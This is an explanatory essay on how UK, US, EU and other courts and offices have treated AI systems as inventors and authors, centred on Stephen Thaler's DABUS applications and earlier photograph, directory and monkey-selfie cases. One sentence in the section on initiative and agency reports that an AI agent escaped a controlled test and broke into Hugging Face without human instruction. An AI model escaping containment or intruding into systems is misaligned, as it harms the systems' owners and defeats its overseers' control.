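# How courts and patent offices have treated AI systems as inventors, authors and actors

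## What the law asks before it credits or blames anyone

Patent law and copyright law give people exclusive rights over inventions and creative works. Both start from a creator, called the inventor in patent law and the author in copyright law. For most of their history, nobody had much reason to ask whether that creator was human. Since 2018, courts and government offices in many countries have had to ask, because some applicants have named AI systems as inventors or authors and others have claimed rights in what an AI system produced for them. Liability law, which is separate, determines who pays when an AI system does damage that nobody told it to do.

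In both fields the result can depend on how someone describes the machine. Suppose an AI system produces the design of a new drinks container. Its owner can tell the patent office that the system invented the container by itself, or he can describe the same events by saying that he invented it with the system's help. In the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the applicant, Stephen Thaler, had chosen the first description for his AI system DABUS, and he lost. Lord Kitchin, writing for all five judges, pointed out that nobody had investigated whether DABUS made the inventions. The patent office could not question Thaler's account of the facts, so every court above it accepted his account too. Lord Kitchin added that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had said that he was the inventor and DABUS a "highly sophisticated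 tool".

American patent examiners start from the second description. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), written for its own staff, treats AI systems as instruments of human inventors, comparable to laboratory equipment or a research database. The office applies this classification to all AI systems, and the first description was a litigant's statement, so neither came from examining a machine.

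It therefore helps to distinguish the parts of a judgment. A finding of fact rests on evidence that somebody weighed. An assumption is a fact that the court accepts because neither side disputes it. A holding is the rule of law on which the decision depends. In the British case, the court assumed that DABUS worked alone and held that an inventor must be human. Lord Kitchin's sentence about the tool was a remark about a case that Thaler had not brought, so it is not binding.

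### Patents, copyrights and the people behind them

A patent is an exclusive right to an invention. For a limited period, generally 20 years from the filing date, nobody else may commercially make, use or sell the invention without the owner's consent. According to the World Intellectual Property Organization's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the invention must be new, must not be obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, and must have some practical use. The applicant must also publish enough detail for a skilled person to repeat it. The usual justification is that without patents, competitors could copy inventions freely and inventors would keep their best ideas secret.

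That justification doesn't obviously require an inventor. A legislature could grant the patent to whoever files first and still get the disclosure. The requirement comes from the rules on who may own the right. Under the UK's *Patents Act 1977*, a patent goes primarily to the inventor. It can also go to someone who already had a better claim to the invention when the inventor made it, such as an employer, or to a successor of either, "and to no other person". Anyone other than the inventor has to claim through the inventor, so without an inventor there is no right to pass on.

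The same Act gives inventors a right to be named on the patent and requires applicants to file a designation of inventor, the formal statement of who the inventor is. An applicant who is not the inventor must also indicate how he acquired the right to the patent. If he does not, the office treats the application as withdrawn. The applicant need only state whom he believes to be the inventor, because the office lacks the resources to investigate every claim, as the UK Supreme Court observed in a case that began with such a statement about a machine.

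The patent on an invention usually belongs to someone other than the inventor. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics reports in *Knowledge and Technology Transfer* that businesses received 85 percent of the about 152,000 ordinary US patents that went to American owners in 2024, while individuals received roughly 8 percent. Employees made the inventions behind nearly all the company patents, and their employers took the rights.

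Copyright protects works such as novels, songs, pictures and computer programs. It covers the expression, not the underlying idea. According to WIPO, protection begins when someone creates the work or fixes it in some form, generally without registration. In the United States, however, owners must register a US work before they can sue over it, so the US Copyright Office has to rule on who is an author. The author is whoever the law treats as the work's creator, and is normally its first owner too. Protection usually ends a set number of years after the author's death. Under US law, an employer counts as the author of what its staff write as part of their jobs, so a company can be an author.

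A company can hold such rights because it is a legal person, meaning anything that the law allows to hold rights and duties. A natural person is a human being. A company has no body or mind, yet it can own a patent, sign a lease and lose a lawsuit. Whether something that isn't human can hold a particular right therefore depends on the statute. On the UK Supreme Court's reading of the 1977 Act, a patent's owner can be either kind of person, but the inventor must be a natural person. However, the Artificial Inventor Project's *Patent*, an account by the group behind Thaler's applications, mentions reports from Cyprus and Monaco that they accept companies as inventors.

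### Three tests for credit

US patent law has the strictest test. The inventor is whoever conceived the invention, and conception means forming in the mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be clear enough that making a working version takes only ordinary skill. If a woman wants a suitcase that won't tip over on kerbs, and her brother sketches where a third wheel goes and how it folds away, he is the inventor. She had only a goal, and the workshop that builds the suitcase is only carrying out his idea.

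Real disputes are about the middle of that process. In *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), the Federal Circuit, the main US appeal court for patents, had to decide who invented the use of the drug AZT against HIV. Scientists at Burroughs Wellcome had chosen AZT, a known compound, after it worked against two mouse viruses. On 4 February 1985 they sent a sample under a code name to the National Institutes of Health, a government research agency, whose scientists could test it against live HIV in human cells. By 6 February the company had drafted a patent application covering formulations and dosages. On 20 February the government laboratory reported by telephone that AZT had worked against HIV in the test.

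Two makers of generic drugs later argued that the company had only a hope until that call, and that the government scientists were joint inventors, meaning that they had contributed significantly to the conception. The judges disagreed on five of the six patents. An inventor need not know that the invention will work, and the tests had confirmed an idea that was already complete. The sixth patent covered the use of AZT to raise a patient's count of certain immune cells. The judges thought the trial court had ruled on that patent too early and sent the question back. They also said that experimenters can be joint inventors if they help to arrive at the settled idea.

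Earlier rulings, which the Federal Circuit cited with approval, also held that a person who knows only what a compound does in the body, and not what the compound is, has not conceived it. According to *2138 Pre-AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(g)*, a chapter of the USPTO's manual for examiners, conception also requires somebody to recognise and appreciate the invention at the time, so a chemist who makes a new form of catalyst without noticing has not yet conceived it.

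In Europe, the inventor is often defined as the person who devised the invention or the person who caused it to be made, and the two tests differ. The British statute defines the inventor as the "actual deviser", which the UK Supreme Court equated with the natural person who came up with the inventive concept, a test close to conception. Germany may be more generous. The Artificial Inventor Project reports that the country's highest civil court held in 2024 that the inventor must be human but need only have caused the invention to be made, though the project is on the side that gains from this reading. The European Patent Convention, the treaty behind the European Patent Office, does not define "inventor".

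Who gets credit for a discovery can depend on whether the law tests for causation or conception. Suppose a cook leaves forty jars of dough to ferment under different conditions, and one reveals a better way to make bread that she would never have predicted. She certainly caused the discovery, but it is less clear that she devised the method, since she didn't have it in mind until she opened the jar. American law might still credit her, because in unpredictable fields it sometimes allows conception to happen at the moment of success. The café owner who bought the jars and told her to start could also get credit under a loose enough causal test, but it is hard to see how the owner could under a conception test.

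Copyright requires an original creative contribution, and the kind and amount required differ by country. American courts require a small degree of creativity, while courts in the European Union look for free and creative choices that make the work the author's own intellectual creation. When someone or something else carries out the work, authorship depends on how far the claimant controlled the final expression. A grandmother who dictates a letter is its author, even though her grandson types it. If she asks him for "something nice about the sea" and he writes a poem, the poem is his, because she supplied only an idea and copyright doesn't protect ideas.

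### Looking for someone to blame

Each of these tests is a form of attribution, the legal step of treating an act, a statement or a creation as that of a particular person. Liability law does the same for harm. In a July 2026 statement, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal group, explained how this works in England and Wales when nobody intended the harm. The routes to liability include contract, negligence, product liability and misrepresentation, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Two of the three advocates listed for Thaler in the Supreme Court patent case were also involved in the statement, Jacob Turner as a drafter and Ryan Abbott as a consulted expert, according to the credits in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* by Lavy, Munden and colleagues.

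Most accident claims rest on fault. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that a claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that harm resulted. A clear example is a shopkeeper who mops the floor and doesn't put out a warning sign. Courts judge carelessness by what a reasonable person would have done in the defendant's place, and only a person can owe the duty or pay the damages.

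Vicarious liability makes one person answer for a wrong that someone else committed. If a delivery driver runs a red light on his round and hits a cyclist, his employer pays, however carefully it hired and trained him. The employer's liability depends on the driver's, much as a company's patent depends on an employee's invention. If an AI system were driving instead, the employer would not be vicariously liable on the orthodox view, because the system is not a person and cannot commit a legal wrong.

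Product liability depends least on anyone's conduct. If a kettle explodes because of a defect, its manufacturer can be liable without proof that anybody was careless. The claimant must still prove the defect and have a producer or seller to sue.

All these routes can fail together, and then the victim bears the loss. Similarly, if nobody qualifies as the inventor, there is no valid patent, and anyone may use the idea once it is public.

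### Initiative is a fact and agency is a status

An AI system can show apparent initiative, meaning that it does things that no human specifically instructed and that look self-directed from outside. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* gives an example from July 2026, when an AI agent from OpenAI reportedly escaped a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, "without direct human instruction". Whether a system behaved this way, and to what extent, is a question of evidence.

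Legal agency is the status of being able to hold rights and duties, or to commit wrongs, in one's own name. Lawyers also use "agency" for the relationship in which one person acts on another's behalf, and engineers call many AI products "agents", but neither usage gives software any legal standing. Legal agency does not depend on the ability to act independently. A company has full legal personality although it can act only through others, and a dog has none even if it slips its lead and bites someone.

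Judges and lawyers who deal with AI have generally treated autonomous behaviour and legal status as separate questions. The taskforce's draft statement, as CMS's *UKJT consultation* describes it, defined AI by its behaviour, as "a technology that is autonomous", meaning that its outputs are hard to predict from its inputs, its reasoning is opaque and its user has limited control over what comes out. British patent officials likewise accepted, for the purposes of Thaler's case, that DABUS had generated the designs autonomously, but denied throughout that this made it an inventor. More evidence of autonomy would not have helped Thaler, because the officials' objection was to DABUS's legal status.

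### How much a decision weighs

A patent or copyright office decides each application, and a court can overrule its decision. Courts can also revoke a patent after it is granted. Offices issue general guidance too, which they can withdraw. The USPTO published guidance on AI-assisted inventions, those that a human makes with the help of AI, in February 2024 and rescinded all of it in November 2025.

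A trial judge's ruling settles the dispute between the parties and may persuade other judges, but it can be reversed on appeal. The Artificial Inventor Project recounts how a single Australian judge accepted an AI system as an inventor in 2021 and a larger bench of the same court later reversed the decision. Appeal rulings matter more because lower courts in countries with an English-style legal system have to follow them. In Germany and most of continental Europe that duty is formally weaker, though lower courts usually follow the highest one. No national ruling binds a court abroad. An official refused Thaler's British applications in 2019. A High Court judge upheld the refusal in 2020, as did the Court of Appeal by two to one in 2021 and the Supreme Court unanimously in 2023. Only the Supreme Court's ruling now settles what "inventor" means in the UK.

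When a top court refuses to hear an appeal, the case ends and the ruling below stands, but the refusal adds no authority to that ruling. Top courts choose many of their cases, and they turn most requests away for reasons that may have nothing to do with who was right. The US Supreme Court therefore did not decide that inventors must be human when it declined Thaler's patent case in April 2023. The American authority for that rule is still the Federal Circuit's 2022 decision.

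## Before 2018: photographs, computer programs and a monkey

Courts take much of their reasoning about AI from rulings on machines and the people who use them, the most important of which involved a camera. Judges made these rulings long before anyone named an AI system as an inventor in a patent application.

### "Oscar Wilde, No. 18"

Early in 1882 Napoleon Sarony, who ran a large photographic business in New York, made a portrait of the writer Oscar Wilde. A printing company sold or offered for sale 85,000 copies of it. Sarony sued and won $610. The company challenged the judgment, and the US Supreme Court decided the case in 1884 as *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony*.

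The company's main argument was that Congress had exceeded its powers by adding photographs to the list of things that people could copyright. The US Constitution allows Congress to protect the "writings" of "authors", so if a photograph was not an author's writing, Sarony had no right to enforce. The company argued that an engraver or painter puts his own ideas into a picture, while a photograph is a "mere mechanical reproduction" of whatever stands in front of the lens. It said that the inventor of the chemicals or the apparatus might deserve a patent, but that everything after the invention was manual operation and the result could be praised only for its accuracy.

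Justice Miller, writing for the court, first considered the word "writings". He reasoned that it could not mean only text, because Congress had protected maps and charts in 1790 and prints in 1802, and many members of the 1790 Congress had helped to draft the Constitution. He thought photographs were probably missing from these early lists only because photography did not yet exist. Miller read "writings" as covering every form in which an author visibly expresses his ideas, and defined an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin".

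Miller conceded that the remaining claim, that a camera merely records, might be true of ordinary photographs, but he wrote of that question, "we decide nothing". He relied instead on the trial court's findings about this photograph. Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume, draperies and other accessories, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted, all from his own "original mental conception". Miller concluded that these facts made Sarony the author. He thought proof of originality mattered even more in copyright than in patent law, because no official examined a book or picture for originality before the law protected it.

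The court held that Congress may protect photographs that express the photographer's own conceptions, and that Sarony's photograph did. It did not hold that everyone who takes a photograph is an author. People who compare an AI system to a camera, as the artist Jason Allen later did with the image generator Midjourney, therefore have to show what they contributed to the picture.

Miller also drew on *Nottage v. Jackson*, an English appeal from the year before. The owners of a London photographic firm had arranged for a group portrait of the Australian cricket team, sent an employee to take it, and registered themselves as its authors. They lost their case against a copier because the employee was the author, and owning the business and ordering the photograph did not make them authors. One of the judges described the author as the "effective cause" of the picture, the man who had put the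 players in position.

### How much creativity is enough

*Sarony* established that a work needs originality, but not how much it needs. The modern American standard comes from a dispute over telephone directories. Rural Telephone Service, a Kansas company, refused to license its listings to Feist Publications, which was compiling a directory for a larger area. Feist used them anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones Rural had planted to catch copiers.

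In *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), the US Supreme Court rejected the view of some lower courts that copyright in a directory could reward the labour of compiling it. The Court required originality, which means that the author created the work independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. The work need not be novel. If two poets who know nothing of each other write the same poem, both poems are original. The standard for creativity is extremely low, but an alphabetical list of names, towns and phone numbers did not meet it, however much effort went into it. By the same logic, spending heavily on computing power cannot earn anyone a copyright in the United States. Justice O'Connor derived the originality requirement from the Constitution's words "authors" and "writings", relying partly on *Sarony*, so Congress can't waive it in an ordinary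 copyright statute.

The European Union's test for copyright began in a 1991 directive on software. As quoted in *Infopaq v DDF* (2009), the directive required member states to protect a computer program if it was "the author's own intellectual creation" and forbade them to apply any other criterion. In that case, the European Court of Justice applied the test to newspaper articles. Infopaq, a Danish clippings service, scanned newspapers and searched them for keywords its clients wanted to follow. Its software kept each keyword with the five words on either side, according to Out-Law's *Eleven-word snippets can infringe copyright, rules ECJ*. The court held that copyright can cover even an eleven-word extract if the extract expresses its author's own intellectual creation, and left the Danish courts to decide whether these extracts did.

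Two years later, in *Painer v Standard* (2011), the European Court of Justice held that copyright can protect a portrait that reflects the photographer's personality and expresses free and creative choices. The court pointed to choices that would have been familiar to Sarony, such as the background, pose and lighting, as well as the framing, the angle and, afterwards, the developing technique or software. Through these choices, the photographer can give the work a "personal touch". The IPKat's *All photos are created equal* (2011) reports that the judges also found nothing in EU law to justify weaker protection for kinds of work that leave less room for creativity.

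It was unclear even then whether the "personal touch" added anything. Wolters Kluwer's *Another piece of the puzzle, or is it?* raised the possibility that this standard differed from the one for computer programs, where personality is harder to detect. The American and European tests may well lead to the same result for a work with no human author, but the European wording makes the difficulty more obvious because it refers to the author's personality.

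### The computer as typewriter

American officials began to worry about computers as authors in the 1960s. In 1965 the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, set out two possibilities: the computer might be only an "assisting instrument" of a human author, or it might itself have conceived and executed the creative elements of the work. Congress set up the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU) in 1974, and the commission issued its final report in 1978, according to Mostly IP History's *Transcribed Proceedings of CONTU* (2017).

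CONTU's *Final Report* found no reasonable basis for thinking that a computer contributes any authorship to a work. It called the computer an "inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter, which works only when a human activates it and does only what a human directs. The commissioners knew of programs that selected notes and arranged them into music, but didn't think these changed the conclusion.

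They concluded from this that the author is whoever employs the computer. The people who wrote the program or supplied the data have no claim to authorship, just as a novelist is not the author of a translation of her novel. The user must still contribute something creative, so "2 + 2 = 4" gets no copyright, whether a computer or a child writes it. The Copyright Office already took a similar approach. When composers submitted music made with a computer, it asked how they had made it and registered the piece only if they had exercised enough control.

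The commission was advisory, and its description of the computer was a judgment about the machines of the 1970s. Judges relied on a similar view of computers in early disputes over machines that issued insurance policies or made trades. The commissioners wrote that the capacity of machines to create independently had "not yet come to pass". They cited a letter from John McCarthy, director of Stanford University's AI laboratory, to support the view that the prospect was too speculative to consider. They therefore never said what should happen if the Register's other possibility came true. They advised Congress to keep watching and change nothing for the time being.

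Their requirement of human creative effort is easier to defend today than their description of the machine, and it doesn't depend on that description. If a computer can do more than its user directs, the user's contribution may be harder to find, but the user still needs to have made one.

### Britain supplies an author by statute

Ten years later the British Parliament addressed the case that CONTU had set aside. Section 178 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 defines a computer-generated work as one "generated by computer in circumstances such that there is no human author". Under section 9(3), the author of a computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work is taken to be the person who undertook the "arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". Protection lasts 50 years from when the work is made.

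According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lord Young, the trade secretary, told Parliament that this was the world's first copyright legislation to deal specifically with AI, and that it would let people invest in AI systems with confidence. Ministers had in mind material such as weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's rules to a problem). India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have similar provisions, which courts have hardly tested.

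British judges have rarely had to apply the section either. The main example is *Nova v Mazooma* (2006), a High Court case about a coin-operated pool game called Pocket Money. Its designer, David Jones, had used a computer to draw the table, the balls, and the cue in many different positions. During play, the program selected from these stored images and combined them to make each frame. Jones's company, Nova, accused two rivals of copying the game. The judge was Mr Justice Kitchin, who wrote the Supreme Court's DABUS judgment 17 years later as Lord Kitchin.

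Kitchin did not need to decide whether Jones or his program had created the frames. If it was Jones, he was the author in the ordinary way. If it was the program, Jones was the author under section 9(3), because he had designed the game's visual elements, devised the rules for generating each frame and written the code. The player was not an author, even though every turn of the knob changed the picture. Kitchin said that all the player had done was "to play the game", and that he had contributed no artistic skill or labour and made none of the arrangements for creating the frames.

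The case is weaker authority than it looks. Kitchin assumed for this part of his analysis that Jones had done all the creative work, and the defendants did not seem to dispute that screen images could be artistic works. Out-Law's *Pool games did not infringe the game that inspired them, says court* (2006) reports that Nova lost because the rivals had not taken a substantial part of Pocket Money. The ruling on section 9(3) therefore did not affect the outcome.

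It also leaves open who makes the arrangements when somebody uses a general-purpose AI system. Kitchin chose the programmer over the user, the reverse of CONTU's answer. The UK government thinks the author will usually be the person who typed the prompt. That is consistent with *Nova* if writing a prompt is more like designing the frames than turning the knob, which presumably depends on the prompt. A company that builds an AI system for millions of strangers hasn't arranged any particular picture the way Jones arranged his frames, but a user who asks for "a cat" hasn't arranged much either.

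### An original work with no author

A more basic objection to section 9(3) is that it covers nothing. The provision applies only to original works, and British courts now use the European test of originality, which requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation. If a person's creative choices shaped the work, it has a human author, so it falls outside the definition in section 178. If nobody's did, it is hard to see how the work can pass the test.

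The test was different in 1988, so Parliament did not overlook an obvious contradiction. *When creative collaboration goes wrong* (Cox, 2019) explains that British courts used to look for labour, skill or judgment, and that European law later led them to look for an intellectual creation that reflects the author's personality. Kitchin was following the older approach when he remarked in *Nova* on the player's lack of skill and labour. *Infopaq* came three years later, so his ruling does not resolve the objection.

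The government doubts that a court would rule that section 9(3) has no effect, since Parliament clearly meant it to do something. It admits that, without case law, nobody knows what would count as an original work made wholly by a machine. A judge could give the provision effect by applying a different standard of originality to computer-generated works, but would have to create that standard.

From December 2024 to February 2025, ministers consulted on whether to keep, clarify or remove the protection in section 9(3). They said they preferred to remove it unless someone produced evidence of its benefits, and respondents produced little. In the online survey, 78 percent of respondents opposed keeping the protection, though fewer than half of all participants in the consultation answered the questions on it, and the creative industries were heavily represented. OpenAI said that removal would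 not affect it, because it does not claim copyright in what its systems generate. But about a third of respondents answered a question about how removal would affect their own organisations, and 41 percent of them expected some harm.

The government made no decision in 2025. A January note by the law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes only an interim update from the two departments involved. The March 2026 report proposed to remove the protection "in the absence of evidence of its ongoing value" and to keep monitoring its use in the meantime. *Unfinished works* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, treats this as short of a final position, and the wording supports that reading. Removal would mainly affect text and images. Sound recordings and films have a separate copyright that rewards the producer's investment and requires no creativity, so a recording of AI-generated music would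 still be protected, as a recording of birdsong is.

In October 2026 Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee responsible for culture, wrote to a minister that the government had not yet said what regulatory action it would take on AI and copyright. Her letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), also asked which department was now in charge. It did not mention section 9(3), which remains law until Parliament repeals it.

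### A macaque with a camera

A monkey has also been put forward as an author. In 2011 the wildlife photographer David Slater left his camera unattended in a reserve on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, and a crested macaque called Naruto allegedly took several pictures of himself with it. Slater published them in a book that named him and his company as the copyright owners. In 2015 the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) sued him on the monkey's behalf for copyright infringement.

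No court investigated who took the pictures. The defendants asked for dismissal before trial, and at that stage American judges take the claimant's allegations as true. Slater would have struggled to deny that the macaque took the pictures, since a caption in his book described it "pressing the shutter button".

The case was decided on standing, the right to bring a claim before a court. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that Naruto met the Constitution's requirements for a lawsuit. The judges did so reluctantly, because they were bound by a 2004 decision of their own court, about whales and dolphins harmed by naval sonar, that they said was wrong. Under that same decision, however, animals can sue under a statute only if it plainly says so, and the Copyright Act does not. The judges added that the Act gives rights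 to an author's "children" and "widow", words that imply the author is human.

PETA pointed out that companies can sue for infringement although the Act does not expressly authorise them to. The judges replied that the Supreme Court already treats companies as persons, and that humans form and own them. Humans also build and own AI systems, so the second reason excludes software less clearly than it excludes monkeys. The requirement that Congress plainly authorise such suits would probably be the larger obstacle for AI systems.

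The judges held that animals cannot sue under the Copyright Act. They did not decide whether Slater owned any rights in the pictures, or whether the pictures had an author. PETA and Slater had tried to end the appeal with a settlement, under which he would give a quarter of his earnings from the book to charities protecting the macaques' habitat. The judges ruled anyway, and noted that Naruto was not a party to the settlement.

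Judge N. R. Smith thought the court had no power to hear the case and should not have reached the copyright question. In a footnote he objected that rights bring duties. A copyright owner has to pay tax on royalties, and everyone has to refrain from deliberately injuring others. Smith asked whether animals, if they could own property, would also be liable for the wrongs they committed, and who would stand in for them.

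## 2018 to 2021: the first patent applications that named an AI as inventor

In autumn 2018 Stephen Thaler, an American AI developer, filed two applications with Britain's patent office. He stated on the forms that he was not the inventor, as is routine when a company files for something its staff devised, but he did not say who was. In July 2019 he named DABUS, an AI system, as the inventor. Over the next two years the British, European and American offices refused his applications, South Africa granted him a patent, and a judge in Australia ruled in his favour.

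Some of this history comes from The Artificial Inventor Project, which is the claimant's own source, so its account of how the inventions came about presents the claimant's side.

### A container and a beacon

The first invention is a container, such as a drinks container, whose wall has a fractal profile, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. Because the wall is about equally thick throughout, a pit on the outside forms a bulge on the inside. According to the abstract, the pits and bulges let several containers lock together, and the shape improves grip and lets heat in and out faster.

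The second invention is a light that pulses about four times a second in an irregular rhythm, which the abstract defines by a fractal dimension of about one-half. A dimension of zero would mean isolated flashes and one would mean continuous light, so the pulses come in clusters, with gaps of many different lengths. The application calls the light a "neural flame". It is meant to stand out from competing lights because people, and some machines, have filters that pick out anomalies.

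### How Thaler says the machine works

DABUS stands for Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience. It grew out of an earlier design that Thaler's company, Imagination Engines, calls a Creativity Machine. That design pairs two artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many small units that adjust their connections as they learn. The first network learns what is known about a field, and an internal disturbance then makes it produce new combinations. The second predicts which combinations people would find novel or important.

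The Federal Court of Australia's *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021) sets out Thaler's description of DABUS, which has many networks that each stand for a single concept. People trained the system by presenting basic concepts to it. The network for money, for instance, learned from the words "money", "currency", "bill" and "capital". The networks then linked up, first in twos and threes and later in longer chains, so that an idea in DABUS is a chain of concepts. Later, the system produced notions of its own and people approved or rejected them, after which it ran freely.

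During the free run, random disturbances to the links produced new chains. DABUS classed a chain as novel if it differed from those it had already encountered. Certain networks, which Thaler calls "hot buttons", represented outcomes that matter, such as pleasure. When a novel chain included a hot button, the system stopped the disturbances, which fixed the chain as a memory. Another network recorded these memories and could report them in words. A chain might run from "container" through "fractal" to something like "easier to hold", and the last link would mark the idea as worth keeping. In an interview published as IPWatchdog's *AI Inventorship* (2023), Thaler compared the process to a brain scan in which one set of regions lights up for an idea, followed by others for its predicted consequences.

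A human could have contributed at several points. People chose the starting concepts and judged the early output, and presumably somebody chose the hot buttons. The Economist's *The inventor who fell in love with his AI* reports that DABUS also "generates a lot of drivel", so it matters a good deal who or what did the sorting. According to the USPTO's *Decision on Petition* (2020), Thaler answered that he had not built DABUS to solve any particular problem or trained it on special data relevant to the invention, and that the machine, not a person, had recognised that the idea was new and important.

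No office or court tested whether DABUS had created the inventions. The hearing officer for the UK Intellectual Property Office (2019) explained that the office takes a named inventor "at face value" and leaves it to others to challenge the name. He wrote that the office "accepts that DABUS created the inventions", but he was following that practice and had weighed no evidence. The American office wrote that it had not determined "who or what actually created the invention". The European office does not check where an invention came from, and the Australian judge accepted Thaler's description only "for present purposes".

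Some commentators outside the proceedings asked whether DABUS had invented anything by itself. IPKat's *The first AI inventor* (2019) looked for evidence, reasoning that a machine able to understand a technical field and add something inventive to it would be an incredible advance. The scholarly article *Artificial intelligence, inventorship and the myth of the inventing machine* criticizes legal commentary for usually skipping the question of what inventing "autonomously" could mean technically. It would help to see the list of hot buttons, the chains that DABUS kept and nobody used, and the steps by which its output became a patent claim.

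### Why Thaler filed first in Britain

British rules give a patent applicant 16 months to name the inventor, counted from the filing date or from the date of an earlier application the applicant relies on. The patent office can examine the invention during that time. According to The Artificial Inventor Project, Thaler filed first in Britain for this reason. The project says he named DABUS only after both applications had passed a preliminary examination for novelty, inventive step and industrial use.

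The order gave Thaler a tactical advantage. An office that learned first that the named inventor was a machine could have refused the form without considering whether there was anything to patent. By July 2019 Thaler could say that an examiner had found two patentable inventions and that only a human inventor was missing. But the examination compared the container and the beacon with what was already known, and the result would have been the same if Thaler had devised both himself, so it is not evidence of whether DABUS invented them.

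### The case for naming the machine

Thaler's side first argued that if DABUS was the "actual deviser" of the container, in the words of the British Act, Thaler would have been making a false statement by entering his own name. The project points out that misrepresenting inventorship can be a crime in the United States and Canada. Naming Thaler would also mislead the public about where the invention came from, and would give people who merely owned a machine the same title as people who do their own inventing. On this view, taking credit for a machine's work wrongs human inventors, not the machine.

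Thaler also argued from incentives. He conceded that the prospect of a patent is unlikely to motivate a machine, but said it can motivate whoever builds the machine, runs it or spends money on what it finds. In medicine, the project argues, most of the cost of a new drug lies in the clinical trials rather than the discovery. A company whose AI system found a promising molecule would therefore need protection from copiers just as much as one whose chemists found it. Without a patent, it might drop the molecule or keep it secret. Robert Jehan, the patent attorney who argued the British case, added that the legislation lists things that nobody can patent, including computer programs "as such", and that inventions made by AI are not on the list.

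Thaler also had to explain why the patent should be his. He accepted that DABUS cannot own anything, so it could not sell or give him any rights. He relied instead on accession, the rule that the owner of a thing owns what it produces, as the owner of a tree owns its fruit and the owner of a cow owns her calf. The project adds the examples of paintings from a 3D printer and bitcoin from a mining computer. The rule is attractive here because it requires no transfer, just as a farmer owns a calf from birth without receiving it from the cow.

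The arguments from honesty and incentives depend on each other more than their presentation suggests. Honesty is a reason not to name a human falsely, but a legislature could respond to an honest application by refusing the patent. The need for incentives is a reason to grant someone a patent, but letting the machine's owner name himself as inventor would provide the same incentive. Both arguments are needed to justify a patent that names DABUS as the inventor. The honesty argument also relies on the untested facts, because if choosing the hot buttons and recognising a good result amounted to devising the container, Stephen Thaler was the inventor and could honestly have been named.

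### Britain: two separate reasons to refuse

The British office objected to Thaler's form in August 2019, and he responded with an amended one. According to the later High Court judgment *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*, the amended form stated that he had identified no person as inventor because the invention was "entirely and solely conceived by DABUS". Before the hearing in November, the office added a line to its manual telling staff that an "AI Inventor" was not acceptable, and Jehan complained that the office had prejudged the case. The hearing officer, Huw Jones, replied that he had first learned of the line from Jehan's written argument, and that the office would change it if he decided the other way.

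Under the Patents Act, an applicant must say which "person or persons" he thinks devised the invention. Jehan argued that "person" has a broad meaning and covers companies elsewhere in the same part of the Act. Jones answered that the courts had long settled that a company cannot be an inventor, and that the drafters had never contemplated a non-human inventor. He concluded that DABUS, as a machine, could not be an inventor under the Act.

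His second ground concerned title, the legal right to the invention. The Act lets someone other than the inventor obtain a patent in certain ways, and owning DABUS did not fit any of them. DABUS had no rights to pass on and could not sign an agreement. Jones knew of no rule that gave an invention to the owner of the machine that made it. He therefore held that Thaler would have failed even if DABUS had counted as an inventor.

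The two grounds would require different changes to the law. Even if a parliament amended the definition of "inventor" to include machines, applicants like Thaler would still have no route to ownership. Accession would give them one if it extended to inventions, without DABUS having to own the invention first. Jones did not analyse the rule at length, but higher British courts later held that it does not apply to intangible things.

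Jones's argument about incentives was weaker. He suggested that a machine's inventions could reach the public without patents, for instance over the internet, and that the machine's owner would decide whether to publish them anyway. This did not answer Thaler's worry that the owner would choose secrecy. But Jones made these remarks after he had decided the case. He agreed that inventions made by AI were likely to become more common, and said the law should change through a wide debate and not be "shoehorned arbitrarily into existing legislation".

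The office was to treat the applications as withdrawn only after the 16 months ended. Jones could have ended the matter at once, but he thought another person might come forward with evidence of having devised the inventions. There is no record that anyone did.

### Europe and the United States

The European Patent Office had refused parallel applications nine days before Jones's decision, after a hearing on 25 November 2019. Its rules require the inventor's "family name, given names and full address". Thaler's side argued that this requirement only served to identify the inventor, and that reading it literally would exclude people with a single name. The office replied that a name also allows a person to exercise rights, and that things have no rights. In summarising its reasons, the EPO (2020) said that an inventor must be able to benefit from the rights that come with that status, which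 requires legal personality.

Thaler first said that he had acquired the invention as DABUS's employer, then corrected this to successor in title. Spoor & Fisher's *DABUS the rise of the inventive machines* reports that the office rejected both versions because a machine without legal personality can neither be an employee nor transfer a right. The office accepted that national law may let the owner of a machine own its output, but treated that as a separate matter from who the inventor is.

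The US application covered only the beacon. American forms ask for an inventor's given name and family name, and Zuhn (2020) reports that Thaler's side entered "[DABUS]" for the first and "(Invention generated by artificial intelligence)" for the second. In April 2020 Robert Bahr, a deputy commissioner at the USPTO, rejected this because of the statute's wording. The statute defines an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter, gives patents to "whoever" invents, and refers to the inventor as "himself or herself" in the oath it requires.

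"Whoever" is the weakest of these, and Bahr needed a dictionary to tie it to natural persons. "Himself or herself" is harder to apply to a machine. Bahr also relied on the test of conception, which courts describe as a mental act. The rulings he cited had held that companies and states could not be inventors. He thought their reasoning was "equally applicable to machines", but the judges had not been asked about machines. Companies also differ from DABUS because no one supposes they invent without people.

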